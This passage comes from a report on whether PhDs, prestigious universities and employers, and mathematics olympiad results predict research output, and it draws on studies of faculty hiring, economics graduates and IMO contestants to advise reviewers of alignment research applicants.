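The best case for PhDs in alignment rests on the shortage, described earlier, of people who can work independently. Someone who has spent years on an open problem has at least practiced deciding what to do after a bad result. PhD students must also read research critically and write for experts, which alignment researchers do all the time. Onishi and Nagaoka found that graduate education led inventors to draw on more scientific literature and a wider range of technical fields. That could help in alignment, where people borrow methods from several disciplines.

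Critics of the PhD route object first to the time it takes. Daniel Ziegler left a machine-learning PhD at Stanford, spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI and got the job. Finishing the degree might have taken him six years. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years add that a PhD begun now may end too late to be much use.

They also complain that a supervisor in an ordinary machine-learning group can tell a student whether an experiment is sound and whether a conference will accept the paper, but may have no view on whether the work makes AI systems safer. Students also need publications, which can pull them towards topics that reviewers like. A student whose supervisor works on alignment has much less of this problem.

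These are mainly reasons not to start a PhD, and they apply less directly when a reviewer is assessing someone who has already finished one. But if many capable people decide that a PhD takes too long, not having one becomes weaker evidence against an applicant, even if doctoral training works well.

Some well-known AI safety researchers don't have a PhD. Chris Olah has no degree. He left university to help an acquaintance fight criminal charges, began machine-learning research on his own and got an internship at Google Brain, which was then one of Google's AI research groups. He later co-founded Anthropic and became one of the best-known researchers in interpretability. Catherine Olsson began a PhD at New York University on computational models of human vision, left to work on AI safety, and later worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and Anthropic.

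Examples like these show that people can do good alignment research without a PhD, so a strict requirement would sometimes exclude excellent researchers. But we can't use them to estimate how often people without PhDs succeed. Five success stories could come from 50 attempts or 5,000, and career guides rarely profile the people who tried and gave up.

Ziegler and Olsson are also not typical of people without PhDs, because good doctoral programmes had already admitted them. If a PhD is informative mostly because programmes select strong applicants, they had most of the useful credential before they left. Olah is the better example of someone who succeeded without that credential.

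### What the share of PhDs on staff can show

Recent counts of PhDs among alignment researchers are scarce. Anthropic's figure of about half, from the previous section, covers all its technical staff, not just its alignment teams.

Older counts of how many AI safety researchers had started a PhD varied a lot. In the early 2020s, a group of these researchers joked in some career advice that the qualification for the field was dropping out of a PhD. Three of them had done so, and almost all the others had a PhD or were working on one. To see whether the group was typical, a reader checked the research staff of three nonprofits, mostly from their websites and LinkedIn pages. The share who had at least started a PhD was one in eight at Redwood Research (not counting recent hires), five in eleven at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one half at the Alignment Research Center. All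 three were tiny, and the field has grown so much since then that these numbers are only of historical interest.

Even an accurate, current count of researchers with PhDs would not show whether PhDs predict good research. Like Anthropic's figure, it would mean little without the share of applicants who have PhDs. If half of a lab's researchers have PhDs but more than half of its applicants did, the lab may have favoured people without them.

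The applicant figures would show whom the lab prefers, but not whether it is right to prefer them. To judge that, we would need to know how well people perform after they are hired, and ideally how the rejected applicants did elsewhere. Comparing employees with each other is not enough, because hiring introduces selection bias. If the lab hired people without PhDs only when they were unusually strong in some other way, a PhD could seem to predict nothing among its staff even if it was a useful predictor among applicants.

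### Unfinished PhDs and PhDs in distant fields

A reviewer should distinguish current enrolment from a finished PhD. A first-year student has shown that they could gain admission to a programme and perhaps little else. A fifth-year student with two good papers has nearly everything a graduate has, except that the examiners have not yet passed them. An application form that lists both students as "doctoral" hides this difference, as did the old staff counts, which included anyone who had started a PhD.

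Leaving early is harder to interpret. Ziegler left and got a job at OpenAI, but other people leave because their research is going badly or because they have fallen out with a supervisor, and a CV may not show the difference. Asking what they finished before leaving and what they did next may help.

Persistence and careful reasoning should carry over fairly well from a PhD in a distant field to alignment research, but knowledge of which problems are worth working on mostly won't. MATS's summer 2026 formula allowed for this by giving less credit for research experience in distant fields. The South African and Japanese studies can't show whether that discount was too large, because they did not follow people who moved into a new field.

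How close a PhD is to the work also depends on the job. A PhD in pure mathematics may be close to theoretical alignment work but far from running experiments on language models, while one in political science may be far from both but close to AI governance. A mathematician with a PhD who applies for an experimental job still needs to show that they can write and debug machine-learning code, as does an applicant without a degree.

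## Does a prestigious university or employer predict research output?

A reviewer who sees Stanford or Google on a CV learns that the institution chose the applicant over many others, and that the applicant then had strong colleagues, funding and equipment. Being chosen is evidence about the applicant, but the colleagues and resources may have raised the applicant's output only during their time there.

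On average, graduates of famous universities have better research records, mainly because their papers are more prominent and, to a lesser extent, because they write more of them. But much of the advantage seems to come from where a researcher works now, and graduates of the same department differ from each other far more than departments do. Nearly all of this evidence concerns professors, and there is much less evidence on employers outside universities.

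### Who gets hired as a professor

*Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 295,089 professors at 368 US universities between 2011 and 2020. Of the professors with a US doctorate, 80% had earned it at 20.4% of universities. Five universities (Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin-Madison and Stanford) had trained 13.8% of them. Depending on the field, only 5 to 23% of professors worked at a more prestigious university than the one where they earned their doctorate. In mathematics and computing, 13% did.

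These figures show who gets hired, not who does better research. The people hiring could see where every candidate had trained, and may have favoured famous universities. A university that awards a lot of PhDs will also supply a lot of professors, and the figures aren't adjusted for how many graduates each university had. The measure of prestige is also partly circular, since Wapman and colleagues count a department as prestigious if other prestigious departments hire its graduates. In Rini's *Steep Hierarchies of Prestige in Academic Hiring*, Daniel Larremore, one of the researchers, says the study can't separate prestige bias from merit, because a purely merit-based system would also produce centres of excellence.

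In fact, a merit system could produce very lopsided hiring from quite small differences in ability. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* makes this point with a statistical model. Suppose that research ability follows a bell curve at two universities, with the same spread at both, and that the average at university A is half a standard deviation higher than at university B. The share of graduates who are good enough to be hired then depends on how high employers set the bar:

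| Bar, in standard deviations above B's average | Graduates of A who clear it | Graduates of B who clear it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.62% | 0.13% | 4.6 |

The same arithmetic applies to a fellowship that accepts one applicant in twenty. If the bar is high, a university whose graduates are only slightly better on average could supply several times as many strong applicants per graduate, which is a reason to give the university's name some weight. But more than 99% of A's graduates fall below the highest bar in the table, so a reviewer can't infer much from the name. If universities like B had ten times as many graduates as universities like A, they would supply about two thirds of the people above even that bar.

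Wapman and colleagues also found that professors from universities that train few faculty left academia at nearly twice the annual rate of other professors. They may have been weaker researchers or had worse jobs with less support, but the study doesn't identify the cause. Wapman and colleagues warn against using their results to shape expectations in hiring decisions, because individual outcomes vary so much.

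### Ivy Plus graduates in economics admissions

Admissions data come closer to a reviewer's situation because they include rejected applicants. In *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) studied 6,320 applications to one top economics PhD programme between 2013 and 2019. They calculated an objective score from each applicant's results on the GRE, a standard test for graduate school, and a subjective score from the referees' ratings and the wording of their letters. They then looked up which applicants got into any top-ten programme, and which of the 2013 to 2015 applicants later became assistant professors at leading departments.

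The referees' opinions predicted admission better than the test did. Both scores also correlated with getting a job at a top department, but an undergraduate degree from an "Ivy Plus" university (the Ivy League plus Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago) had a larger effect than either. Ivy Plus graduates were also twice as likely as other applicants to get into a top-ten programme.

This may partly be snobbery, but Bai and colleagues point out that Ivy Plus students have already passed a very demanding selection process, which a graduate admissions committee doesn't have the resources to repeat. If committees were overvaluing the university's name, the Ivy Plus students they admitted should have done worse afterwards than the others. Instead, those students were much more likely to become assistant professors at top-ten departments, so Bai and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the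 committees used their information efficiently and fairly.

Failing to reject a hypothesis is weaker than confirming it, and the outcome here is getting a job rather than producing research. If admissions and hiring committees shared a bias towards famous universities, Ivy Plus graduates would do well at both stages and the test would not detect the bias.

Part of the Ivy Plus advantage may also come from access to good referees. In these data, referees who wrote letters for several applicants were more influential than those who wrote only one, and their ratings followed the applicants' test scores more closely. They also tended to be more productive researchers. Students at universities with few active researchers will find it hard to meet such referees.

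Even if the committees were right on average, the policy disadvantages an equally able student who went elsewhere, perhaps because of money. Bai and colleagues note that students may benefit from attending a selective university simply because they are then grouped with other highly skilled people. A reviewer who can look at individual evidence has less need to judge applicants by group.

### Where researchers trained and where they work

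Barnard and colleagues' South African study estimated that selection and training contributed about equally to researchers' later ratings. In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) tried to isolate a separate factor, the benefit of currently working somewhere good. They used the careers of 2,453 computer science professors at all 205 PhD-granting departments in the US and Canada.

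Their method relies on the move from a PhD to a first faculty job. Some people with very different training end up in similar departments, and some people with similar training end up in very different departments. Way and colleagues formed pairs of both kinds, matched them on such things as age, gender and subfield, and compared their first five years as professors:

| What the pair shared | Who is compared | Extra papers | Extra citations |
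|---|---|---|---|
| Similarly prestigious workplaces | The one with more prestigious training against the other | No significant difference | 301 |
| Similarly prestigious training and similar earlier output | The one with the more prestigious job against the other | 5.1 | 344 |

So the number of papers depended on where people worked, not where they had trained, while citations depended on both. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, also found that computer scientists' productivity was related to their current department but not their previous one.

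The person with the more prestigious job published an average of 5.1 more papers, but published more in only 57% of the pairs, so guessing from the workplace alone would have been little better than a coin toss.

Way and colleagues conclude that the prestige of a doctorate has a limited role in predicting scientific contributions. It could matter more among applicants than they suggest, because everyone in their data already had a faculty job. A department that values prestigious training may demand better papers or stronger letters from candidates without it, and this selection bias could make prestige look less predictive among those hired.

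The result for workplaces could have a similar problem if the best departments recognised promise that the matching missed. Way and colleagues doubt this, because more promising people should already have been publishing more before they were hired, and the difference was small. For every ten places higher a department ranked, its new professors had written 0.28 more papers over the previous five years, which comes to about five papers between the top and bottom fifths of departments. The gap after hiring was 17 papers, so selection could explain some of it but probably not most of it. Professors also left at similar rates at every level of prestige, so the top departments weren't getting rid of more of their weaker people.

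*Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) found a different pattern when it compared foreign-trained and American-trained professors in the US. The foreign-trained professors published 1.13 more papers a year, and more papers in the top 1%. Compared only with colleagues of the same rank in the same institution, field and year, they still published 0.89 more papers, but their advantage in top papers almost disappeared. How much these professors publish therefore seems to depend on the person, while the prominence of their work seems to depend on where they are employed. The study is about country of training, not prestige, and it compares only people who had passed the same hiring filter. Still, it is a reason not to assume that Way and colleagues' result for paper counts holds generally.

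### Extra labour at elite universities

Professors at elite universities publish more partly because more people work for them. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) combined data on 78,802 professors in 25 disciplines with a federal survey that counts graduate students and postdocs. Professors at the most prestigious universities published roughly twice as many papers a year as those at the least prestigious.

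Zhang and colleagues divided each professor's papers into those written with junior members of the professor's research group and those written without them. Professors averaged 1.92 papers a year in disciplines where they normally publish with their group and 1.05 in other disciplines, but the number they wrote without group members was almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.78. So the extra papers came from the group, and elite universities have bigger groups. In disciplines where publishing with the group is normal, the top tenth of universities had 4.2 times as many funded junior researchers per professor as the bottom tenth. The gap is wider in the physical sciences, where Physics World's *Why it pays to join a big research group* gives averages of 4.5 and 0.5 per professor.

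Zhang and colleagues conclude that labour, rather than greater skill or insight, largely explains why elite universities dominate, but their figures leave more room for other explanations. They ranked universities in ten levels of prestige. With each level up, professors wrote 0.06 more papers a year with their group and 0.04 more without it. From the bottom level to the top, that adds up to about 0.9 extra papers a year, two fifths of them written without the group. The researchers call the increase in papers without the group modest and say they can't explain it. It might come from ability, lighter teaching or better colleagues.

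They also followed 778 professors who changed universities in mid-career. Those who moved somewhere with more funded labour later had, on average, 0.9 more group members than those who moved somewhere with less. This is good evidence that the size of a research group depends on the university as well as the professor's talent for attracting students. It is less direct evidence about output, because the comparison measured group size rather than papers.

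The figures for students and postdocs are more relevant to choosing newcomers. Their output rose by only 0.0075 papers a year with each step up in prestige, or less than 0.07 from bottom to top. Junior researchers at prestigious universities therefore published barely more papers than those elsewhere. But paper counts don't measure quality. Zhang and colleagues also identified group members by the papers they had written with a professor, so students who never published are missing from the data. If such students are more common at less prestigious universities, the true gap is larger.

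In alignment research, the equivalent of extra students may be computing power, engineering support and access to a company's unreleased models. A researcher who wrote three papers at a leading lab may have needed all of these, so a fellowship that offers less should not expect the same rate of output from that person.

### Variation among graduates of the same department

Economists have studied what happens to everyone who graduates from a department, including those who never become professors. They often count output in "AER-equivalent" papers. A paper in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, counts as one. A paper in a lesser journal counts as a fraction, and co-authors split the credit.

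*The Research Productivity of New PhDs in Economics* (Conley and Onder, 2014) covers people who finished PhDs at North American departments between 1986 and 2000. At the top ten departments as a group, the median graduate had published the equivalent of fewer than 0.03 *American Economic Review* papers after six years, too few to earn tenure almost anywhere. *Surprisingly high non-success?* (2014), a blog post that quotes the article at length, adds that the median was zero in most of the top five departments. A PhD from a famous department is therefore a poor guarantee of published research, although many economists take jobs where nobody expects them to publish, so a zero doesn't always mean that someone tried to do research and failed.

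Conley and Onder also ranked each department's graduates by their publications and compared graduates at the same percentile. Carnegie Mellon's 85th-percentile graduate had a stronger record than those of Chicago, Pennsylvania, Stanford and Berkeley. Conley and Onder suggest that hiring committees could use such results when they weigh a candidate's class rank against the department's reputation. But these percentiles are based on publications six years after graduation, and a committee can only guess a new graduate's future percentile from their work, letters and grades.

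An earlier paper from an overlapping team is kinder to the top departments. Conley, Crucini and colleagues (2011), in *Incentives and the Effects of Publication Lags on Life Cycle Research Productivity*, left out the roughly half of graduates who had published nothing within six years. For people who graduated around 1999, the averages for the rest were:

| After six years | Top thirty departments | Other departments |
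|---|---|---|
| Papers, with credit split among co-authors | 2.47 | 2.16 |
| AER-equivalent papers | 0.37 | 0.12 |

Graduates of the top thirty wrote only 14% more papers, but their output was about three times as large when papers were weighted by journal. The weights are steep, since a paper in any journal outside the top 65 counts for 0.012. A less steep set of weights also gave a ratio of about three to one in published pages.

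Better papers are an obvious explanation for this gap. Editors and reviewers may also favour papers from universities they recognise. Wapman and colleagues cite evidence that prestigious affiliations help papers get accepted when reviewers can see who wrote them. Anyone who counts the affiliation and the journal's name as separate evidence of quality may therefore be giving credit for the same affiliation twice.

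Individuals differed by much more than threefold. Among all published graduates in the same cohort, the median was 0.05 AER-equivalent papers, the 90th percentile was 0.73, and the 99th was 2.48, about 50 times the median. A reviewer who knows only the department should therefore prefer a graduate of the top thirty, but will still be mostly uncertain about how much that graduate will publish. *Research Productivity of Economics PhDs*, another post, quotes Conley and Onder's summary that lower-ranked departments regularly produce stars, but less often than higher-ranked ones.

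The supervisor, as well as the university, may help predict research output. *Early Career Research Production in Economics* (García-Suaza, Otero and Winkelmann, 2018) found that new economists' output was positively related to both the rank of their university and the quality of their adviser. At universities outside the top group, students of the best advisers always published more. At top universities, working with the most productive academics made no difference unless the student also became their co-author. This doesn't prove that the advisers caused the difference, because strong students may find strong advisers. Still, someone who worked closely with a good alignment researcher at an obscure university could easily be a better prospect than someone who barely saw a famous supervisor at Stanford.

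### What a job at a famous company adds

Past jobs are a weaker predictor than most employers probably assume. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, pooled 81 samples comparing workers' experience before they were hired with what they did afterwards. After the usual upward corrections, the correlation between experience and job performance was 0.06, based on 44 samples and 11,785 people, so experience explained less than half of one per cent of the variation in performance. Schmidt and Hunter's older figure for years of job experience was higher, at 0.18, but still low.

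The studies behind the 0.06 figure measured experience crudely, by its amount, length or type. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found some signs, from only a few studies, that experience of specific tasks predicts how well people do in training. In *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019), Van Iddekinge says employers should find better ways to measure experience rather than ignore it. Selection bias among those admitted probably also lowers the figure.

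None of this evidence tests whether a famous employer is a better sign than an obscure one. A count of years of experience treats three years at Google the same as three years at a small insurance company. Research on employer prestige is scarce, so a reviewer has to reason mostly by analogy with universities.

An employer's name on a CV shows that the applicant passed its hiring process. That is useful if the process was selective and tested something relevant. But large companies hire for thousands of roles, and standards vary between teams and years, so an outsider usually can't tell how hard a particular job was to get. Someone hired as a research engineer at an AI lab has probably passed a more relevant test than someone hired there in sales.

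The skills people gain on the job are a separate matter. A programmer who has spent several years in a large production codebase has probably learned to read unfamiliar code, test changes before they break other people's work, and find faults in systems that no one person fully understands. These skills are valuable to an alignment team that maintains shared tools for training or evaluating models. They matter less in a three-month project, where one or two people may write all the code and throw most of it away. Demand for them may also fall as AI agents do more of the coding.

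People can also learn these skills without working at a famous company. Someone who has maintained a busy open-source project may have all of them, while an employee of a famous company may have spent three years adjusting configuration files. A reviewer will learn more by asking applicants what they built, what went wrong and which parts they did themselves than by looking at the company's name. For open-source work, the reviewer can also check the answers against the public record.

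People who leave a famous employer lose some of what it provided. Way and colleagues cite research on star knowledge workers who changed employers to suggest that their findings aren't limited to universities. At an AI lab, an employee may rely on internal tools, experienced colleagues and far more computing than a fellowship can offer. A strong record there is good evidence that the person can use such resources well, but weaker evidence that they could start a project from nothing.

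### When a reviewer can read the work

An affiliation is most useful when a reviewer has little else to go on. Bai and colleagues give a simple mathematical model of how to combine two imperfect signals of ability. Each signal has a correlation with true ability, γ, and its errors are unrelated to the errors of the other signal. The best forecast is then a weighted sum of the two signals, in which each one's weight is proportional to

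γ / (1 − γ²)

Suppose that an applicant's affiliation correlates with research ability at 0.25, a number chosen only for illustration. Suppose also that the reviewer can form an impression of the applicant's work, which may be rough or thorough:

| Evidence from the work | Accuracy of the work alone | Accuracy with the affiliation added | Weight on the work relative to the affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
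| None | 0 | 0.25 | – |
| A quick look (correlation of 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 2.5 to 1 |
| A careful reading (correlation of 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 8.3 to 1 |

Accuracy here means the correlation between the forecast and true ability. In this model, the affiliation always adds some accuracy unless the other signal is perfect, and Bai and colleagues prove that this holds in general under their assumptions. But the gain quickly becomes too small to matter, except perhaps between two applicants who are otherwise tied.

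The errors are probably related. A good laboratory improves its students' papers through better ideas, more computing power and stronger co-authors, so the paper already contains some of the information the affiliation would add. In some cases the affiliation should even count slightly against an applicant. If two people wrote equally good papers, one with a large group and plenty of computing power and the other alone on a borrowed machine, the second has arguably shown more ability. The reviewer would need to know who did what, because the person in the large group may have done the hardest part.

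A prestigious affiliation can also affect how a reviewer reads the work. The reviewer may think an unclear argument is deep if it comes from someone at MIT, but confused if it comes from an unknown applicant. A programme can avoid most of this bias by hiding names and affiliations until reviewers have scored the writing sample or research plan.

Past research does seem worth looking at. According to the literature review in *The value of interdisciplinary exposure*, several studies found that what students produce during a PhD predicts their later academic success. Those studies share some of the problems above, since a student with good resources often moves on to a job with good resources.

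Some applicants' past work is hard to judge. An engineer may have spent years on confidential code, and a junior co-author on a paper with 20 names may have done nearly all of the experiments or almost none. The affiliation is still some evidence in these cases, but a short work test or a conversation with someone who supervised the applicant is usually better evidence.

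## Do mathematics olympiad results predict research output?

Olympiad results do predict research output in mathematics. People who scored higher at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) later published more mathematics, and medallists have won far more than their share of major science prizes. But most of those prizes went to people who never won a medal, and the evidence concerns mathematicians and scientists rather than alignment researchers.

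### How the contest works

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for people under 20 who have not started university. More than 100 countries take part, and each can send up to six contestants. They get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day to solve them. The problems cover geometry, number theory, algebra and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things), and require no university mathematics. Each is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

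About half the contestants win a medal, with roughly two silvers and three bronzes for every gold. That comes to about 50 golds and 300 medals a year. The cutoff for each medal depends on how all the contestants scored that year. In 2000, contestants needed 30 points for gold, 21 for silver and 11 for bronze.

Each country picks its own team, usually through several rounds of contests. In the United States, students who do very well in an open competition go on to a second one, and the top 500 from that enter the national olympiad. Further tests and training camps reduce them to a team of six. In Brazil, about 18 million children enter the national olympiad for public schools. The seventh-best student in a strong country doesn't compete internationally, even if they could have won a gold medal, so not having a medal is very weak evidence against anyone.

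Unlike degrees and affiliations, IMO scores are directly comparable because every contestant sits the same paper. A score of 25 points means much the same for a contestant from Vietnam as for one from France.

### Scores and later work in mathematics

Agarwal and Gaule (2018), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. They looked up which of them later earned a PhD in mathematics and counted their mathematical publications and citations up to 2015. Then they estimated how much each outcome rose with every extra point, comparing people from the same country and adjusting for the year in which they competed:

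| Outcome | Average for all contestants | Change per extra point | Implied change for 10 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD in mathematics | 22% | 1 percentage point | 10 percentage points |
| Publications | 3.3 | 2.6% | about 30% |
| Citations | 35 | 4.5% | about 55% |
| Speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.03 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points |

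Ten points is about the gap between the silver and gold cutoffs in 2000. The percentages for publications and citations are approximate because Agarwal and Gaule added one to each person's count to include people who had published nothing.

IMO scores alone explained about 8% of the variation in publications, a modest correlation of about 0.28. The participants had already beaten nearly everyone in their countries, so their range of ability was severely restricted. The correlation would presumably be higher among mathematics students in general.

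High scorers produce more research partly because they are more likely to become mathematicians. But scores also predicted output among the roughly 1,000 contestants who earned a PhD in mathematics, with each extra point associated with about 2% more publications and 4% more citations. When Agarwal and Gaule compared people who had competed in the same year and then attended the same graduate school, an extra point was still associated with 1.7% more publications, although this estimate is less certain. So a score from age 17 or 18 adds some information about future output beyond where someone went to graduate school.

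Medals also predicted publications much better than department prestige did among mathematics PhDs. Agarwal and Gaule studied 89,068 people who finished a mathematics PhD between 1990 and 2010, including 145 IMO gold medallists and 520 silver and bronze medallists. A gold medal was associated with about 3.5 times as many publications as no medal, and a silver or bronze with about three times as many, again after adding one to each count. A PhD from a top ten department was associated with about 12% more publications than one from elsewhere.

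The *Online Appendix* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) to the published study shows that a point on problem 3 or 6, normally the hardest, was associated with nearly twice as large an increase in publications and citations as a point on the other four problems. Hard problems may come closer to testing what research requires. They may also just better separate the best contestants, many of whom get full marks on the easier problems.

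These results could be a poor guide to current applicants for two reasons. First, mathematics careers depend on opportunity as well as ability. The published version of *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) reports that contestants from low-income countries published about a third less than those from rich countries with the same score. Second, medallists' career choices may have changed since 2000. *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up?*, in the newsletter xquant, reports that the proportion taking PhDs has fallen by about 1 percent a year over 15 years, and offers the guess that jobs in technology and finance have become more attractive.

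### What happens at the medal cutoffs

High scorers might do well because a medal gives them confidence or gets them into a better university. Agarwal and Gaule tested this by comparing contestants just above a medal cutoff with those just below it. Nobody knows the cutoffs during the contest, so landing one point above or below is largely luck. If the medal itself helps, later achievement should jump at the cutoff instead of rising smoothly with the score.

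They found no jump in later achievement at the medal cutoffs. With the three cutoffs combined, a better medal was associated with a 1.4 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics PhD and 1.2% more publications, both well within the range expected by chance. Higher scorers still did better later on among gold medallists and among bronze medallists.

The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. A better medal could raise publications by up to about 15%, as much as six extra points would predict. The results for single cutoffs are even noisier. People who just made bronze were 11 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics PhD than those who just missed it. A bronze medal is unlikely to put people off mathematics, and one odd result among the twelve that Agarwal and Gaule report could easily be chance.

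If the medal adds little beyond the score, a reviewer should look at the score. Someone who missed gold by a point is about as promising as someone who just got it, and both are probably less promising than someone with a perfect score, even though the two gold medalists have the same line on their CVs. The official IMO website lists every contestant's points on each problem.

The comparison can't detect any career benefit from making the national team, attending the training camps or having the IMO on a CV, because contestants who just missed a medal had those advantages too.

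The test also doesn't separate natural ability from practice. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean how well someone solves problems as a teenager, whatever the reason. Coaching has some effect. In a later randomised trial by Gaule, students offered an advanced course did better on combinatorics at the IMO. This matters to a reviewer only if coaching raises scores without making people better at mathematics. It probably does a little, since contestants learn standard tricks that rarely come up in research.

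### Fields Medals and other prizes

The Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, goes to at most four people under 40 every four years. Former International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) medallists won 14 of the 26 awarded between 1994 and 2018. According to the IMO's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026), two of the four 2026 winners, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, had won IMO gold, while the other two, John Pardon and Hong Wang, were not former contestants.

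Fourteen of the 26 Fields medallists had won IMO medals, a very high share for a contest that awards about 300 medals a year. Agarwal and Gaule calculated that an IMO gold medallist with a mathematics PhD was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a PhD graduate of a top ten department. That ratio is based on a handful of winners, and the Fields Medal's age limit favours people who started early. The ratio also doesn't account for the 12 winners whom a search restricted to IMO medallists would have missed. As a filter for Fields medallists, an IMO medal has a recall of about 54% and a precision of about 0.4%.

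Agarwal and Gaule later worked with Yuyan Jiang on a wider range of prizes and on the five oldest science olympiads, which cover mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology. They published two quite different sets of figures:

| | November 2024 draft | September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of major science prizes won by olympiad participants (2024) or medallists (2025) | 5% | 10% |
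| IMO gold medallists who win a major prize | 1 in 56 | 3 in 100 |
| Their rate compared with MIT graduates | 40 times | 60 times |

For the 2024 draft of *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang chose 126 prizes, partly by how many people viewed each prize's Wikipedia page. They found 2,124 winners between 2010 and 2023, of whom 107 had taken part in an olympiad. The 2025 version refers to the world's most prestigious science prizes. A shorter list could have raised the share won by olympiad medallists, especially if more of its prizes were in mathematics. But it could not by itself have raised the success rate of IMO gold medallists from 1.8% to 3%. For that, the researchers must have found more winners or divided by a smaller group of medallists.

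The newer figures should replace the old ones, but such a large change within a year suggests that the results depend heavily on which prizes and years the researchers count. Choosing the prizes is also difficult. *The “Missing Nobels”* (Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, 2026) ranks the 99 most prestigious prizes and finds that they are spread unevenly across fields. An olympiad will look more predictive if its field has many prizes for few researchers.

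The comparison with MIT is also less impressive than it sounds, because many MIT graduates never tried to become scientists, whereas anyone who wins an IMO gold medal has already spent years on mathematics for its own sake. Comparing gold medalists with MIT's best mathematics students would produce a much smaller ratio.

Some people will read these figures as proof that olympiads find the best scientists, and others will point out that 90% of the prizes went to someone else. Both can be right. Suppose that the people born in one year eventually win 100 major prizes, and that 1,000 of them were olympiad medallists:

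| | Prizewinners | People | Chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad medallists | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Everyone else | 90 | about 130 million | less than one in a million |

The medallists are more than ten thousand times as likely to win as people in general, but they win only a tenth of the prizes because there are so few of them. A medallist's advantage over the other applicants to an alignment programme must be far smaller, because most of those applicants have studied mathematics, computer science or something similar.

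The 10% may understate how many future prize-winning scientists today's olympiads could identify, because many scientists who won prizes after 2010 were teenagers when the contests were small. In 1985, about 345 people from 38 countries took part in any of the olympiads, compared with about 1,800 people in 2022.

### Are early and later stars different people?

Güllich and colleagues conclude in their review that early and later stars are mostly different people, which seems to contradict all this. They write that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion" for finding future world-class performers. Their evidence comes mainly from sport, chess, music and Nobel Prizes, and does not include olympiad results.

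The finding that nearly 90% of early and late stars are different people depends on an unusual measure. Güllich and colleagues take everyone who was a star early, late or both, and calculate the share who were stars both times. This share must be small when one group is much larger than the other. By the same measure, IMO medallists and Fields medallists are more than 99% different people, even though over half of the Fields medallists had won an IMO medal. The figure would still be above 99% if all of them had.

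One of the review's examples has this problem. It reports that children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for salary are 99% different people. But the top 5% is five times as large a group as the top 1%, so the two groups would be 80% different even if every gifted child had become a top earner.

Alex Dimakis, a computer scientist, accused the review by Güllich and colleagues of neglecting base rates. Most adult stars come from outside the early elite because nearly everybody is outside it. Güllich and colleagues acknowledge this point and calculate that young athletes who reach international junior championships are 49 times as likely as others to reach the senior ones. A selector with few places seems to have little reason to ignore an advantage that large.

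The review also claims that the very best adults had usually been behind their peers when young. Michel Nivard, quoted by the Danish blog Punditokraterne in *Selektions bias* (2025), objects that early and adult performance are positively related in the population and that "conditioning on elite status reverses the association". This is another example of Berkson's paradox. According to the preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, the size of the distortion depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

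Whether selection can reverse a relation depends on how people got into the sample. Imagine nine young players who each score 1, 2 or 3 for early performance and 1, 2 or 3 for later improvement, with every combination occurring once. Adult performance equals improvement plus a quarter of the early score, so being good early helps slightly. These are the average adult performances:

| Early score | All nine players | Players whose two scores total at least 4 | Players whose adult performance is at least 3 |
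|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 3.75 |

The relation reverses in the third column, where a good early score could get a player into the sample despite little later improvement. It stays positive in the last column, where players were selected only on adult performance. Selecting this way usually weakens a positive relation without reversing it.

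So the critics' explanation works where early success helped people stay in the running. This is very plausible in sport, because academies and national squads give promising juniors coaching and money that late developers do not get. It may also be true of scientists. Güllich and colleagues compare 330 Nobel laureates with 1,595 nominees who never won, and an impressive early record could help a scientist get nominated.

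It fits their chess data less well, because they picked the players by adult ranking. Players who reached the world's top three were rated 62 points lower at age 14 than those who only reached fourth to tenth place. But the comparison includes only 24 players, so a few unusual careers could have produced the gap.

Güllich and colleagues anticipate two statistical objections, range restriction and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones). They answer that neither would turn a positive relation into a negative one. That is a reasonable reply to those objections, but the kind of selection Nivard describes can make a positive relation negative.

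It still holds that filtering on early success misses many people who later excel. This finding is a simple count and does not depend on any theory of how talent develops. The negative correlation is no reason for a reviewer to mark a medallist down.

Agarwal and Gaule's study is also much better suited to this question. They followed everyone who had competed at the IMO, including those who did not later succeed, so selection on adult success could not have distorted the result. Competitors with higher scores tended to have better careers, even among gold medallists.

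The review's advice about breadth calls for similar caution. Nobel laureates had studied or worked in other disciplines more often than winners of national awards, and Güllich and colleagues suggest that trying several fields helps people find one that suits them. That would be encouraging for alignment, which recruits many people from other fields. But this comparison, too, includes only people who had already succeeded, and those who spent years on other things may have needed more ability to reach the top.

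### Contest problems and research problems

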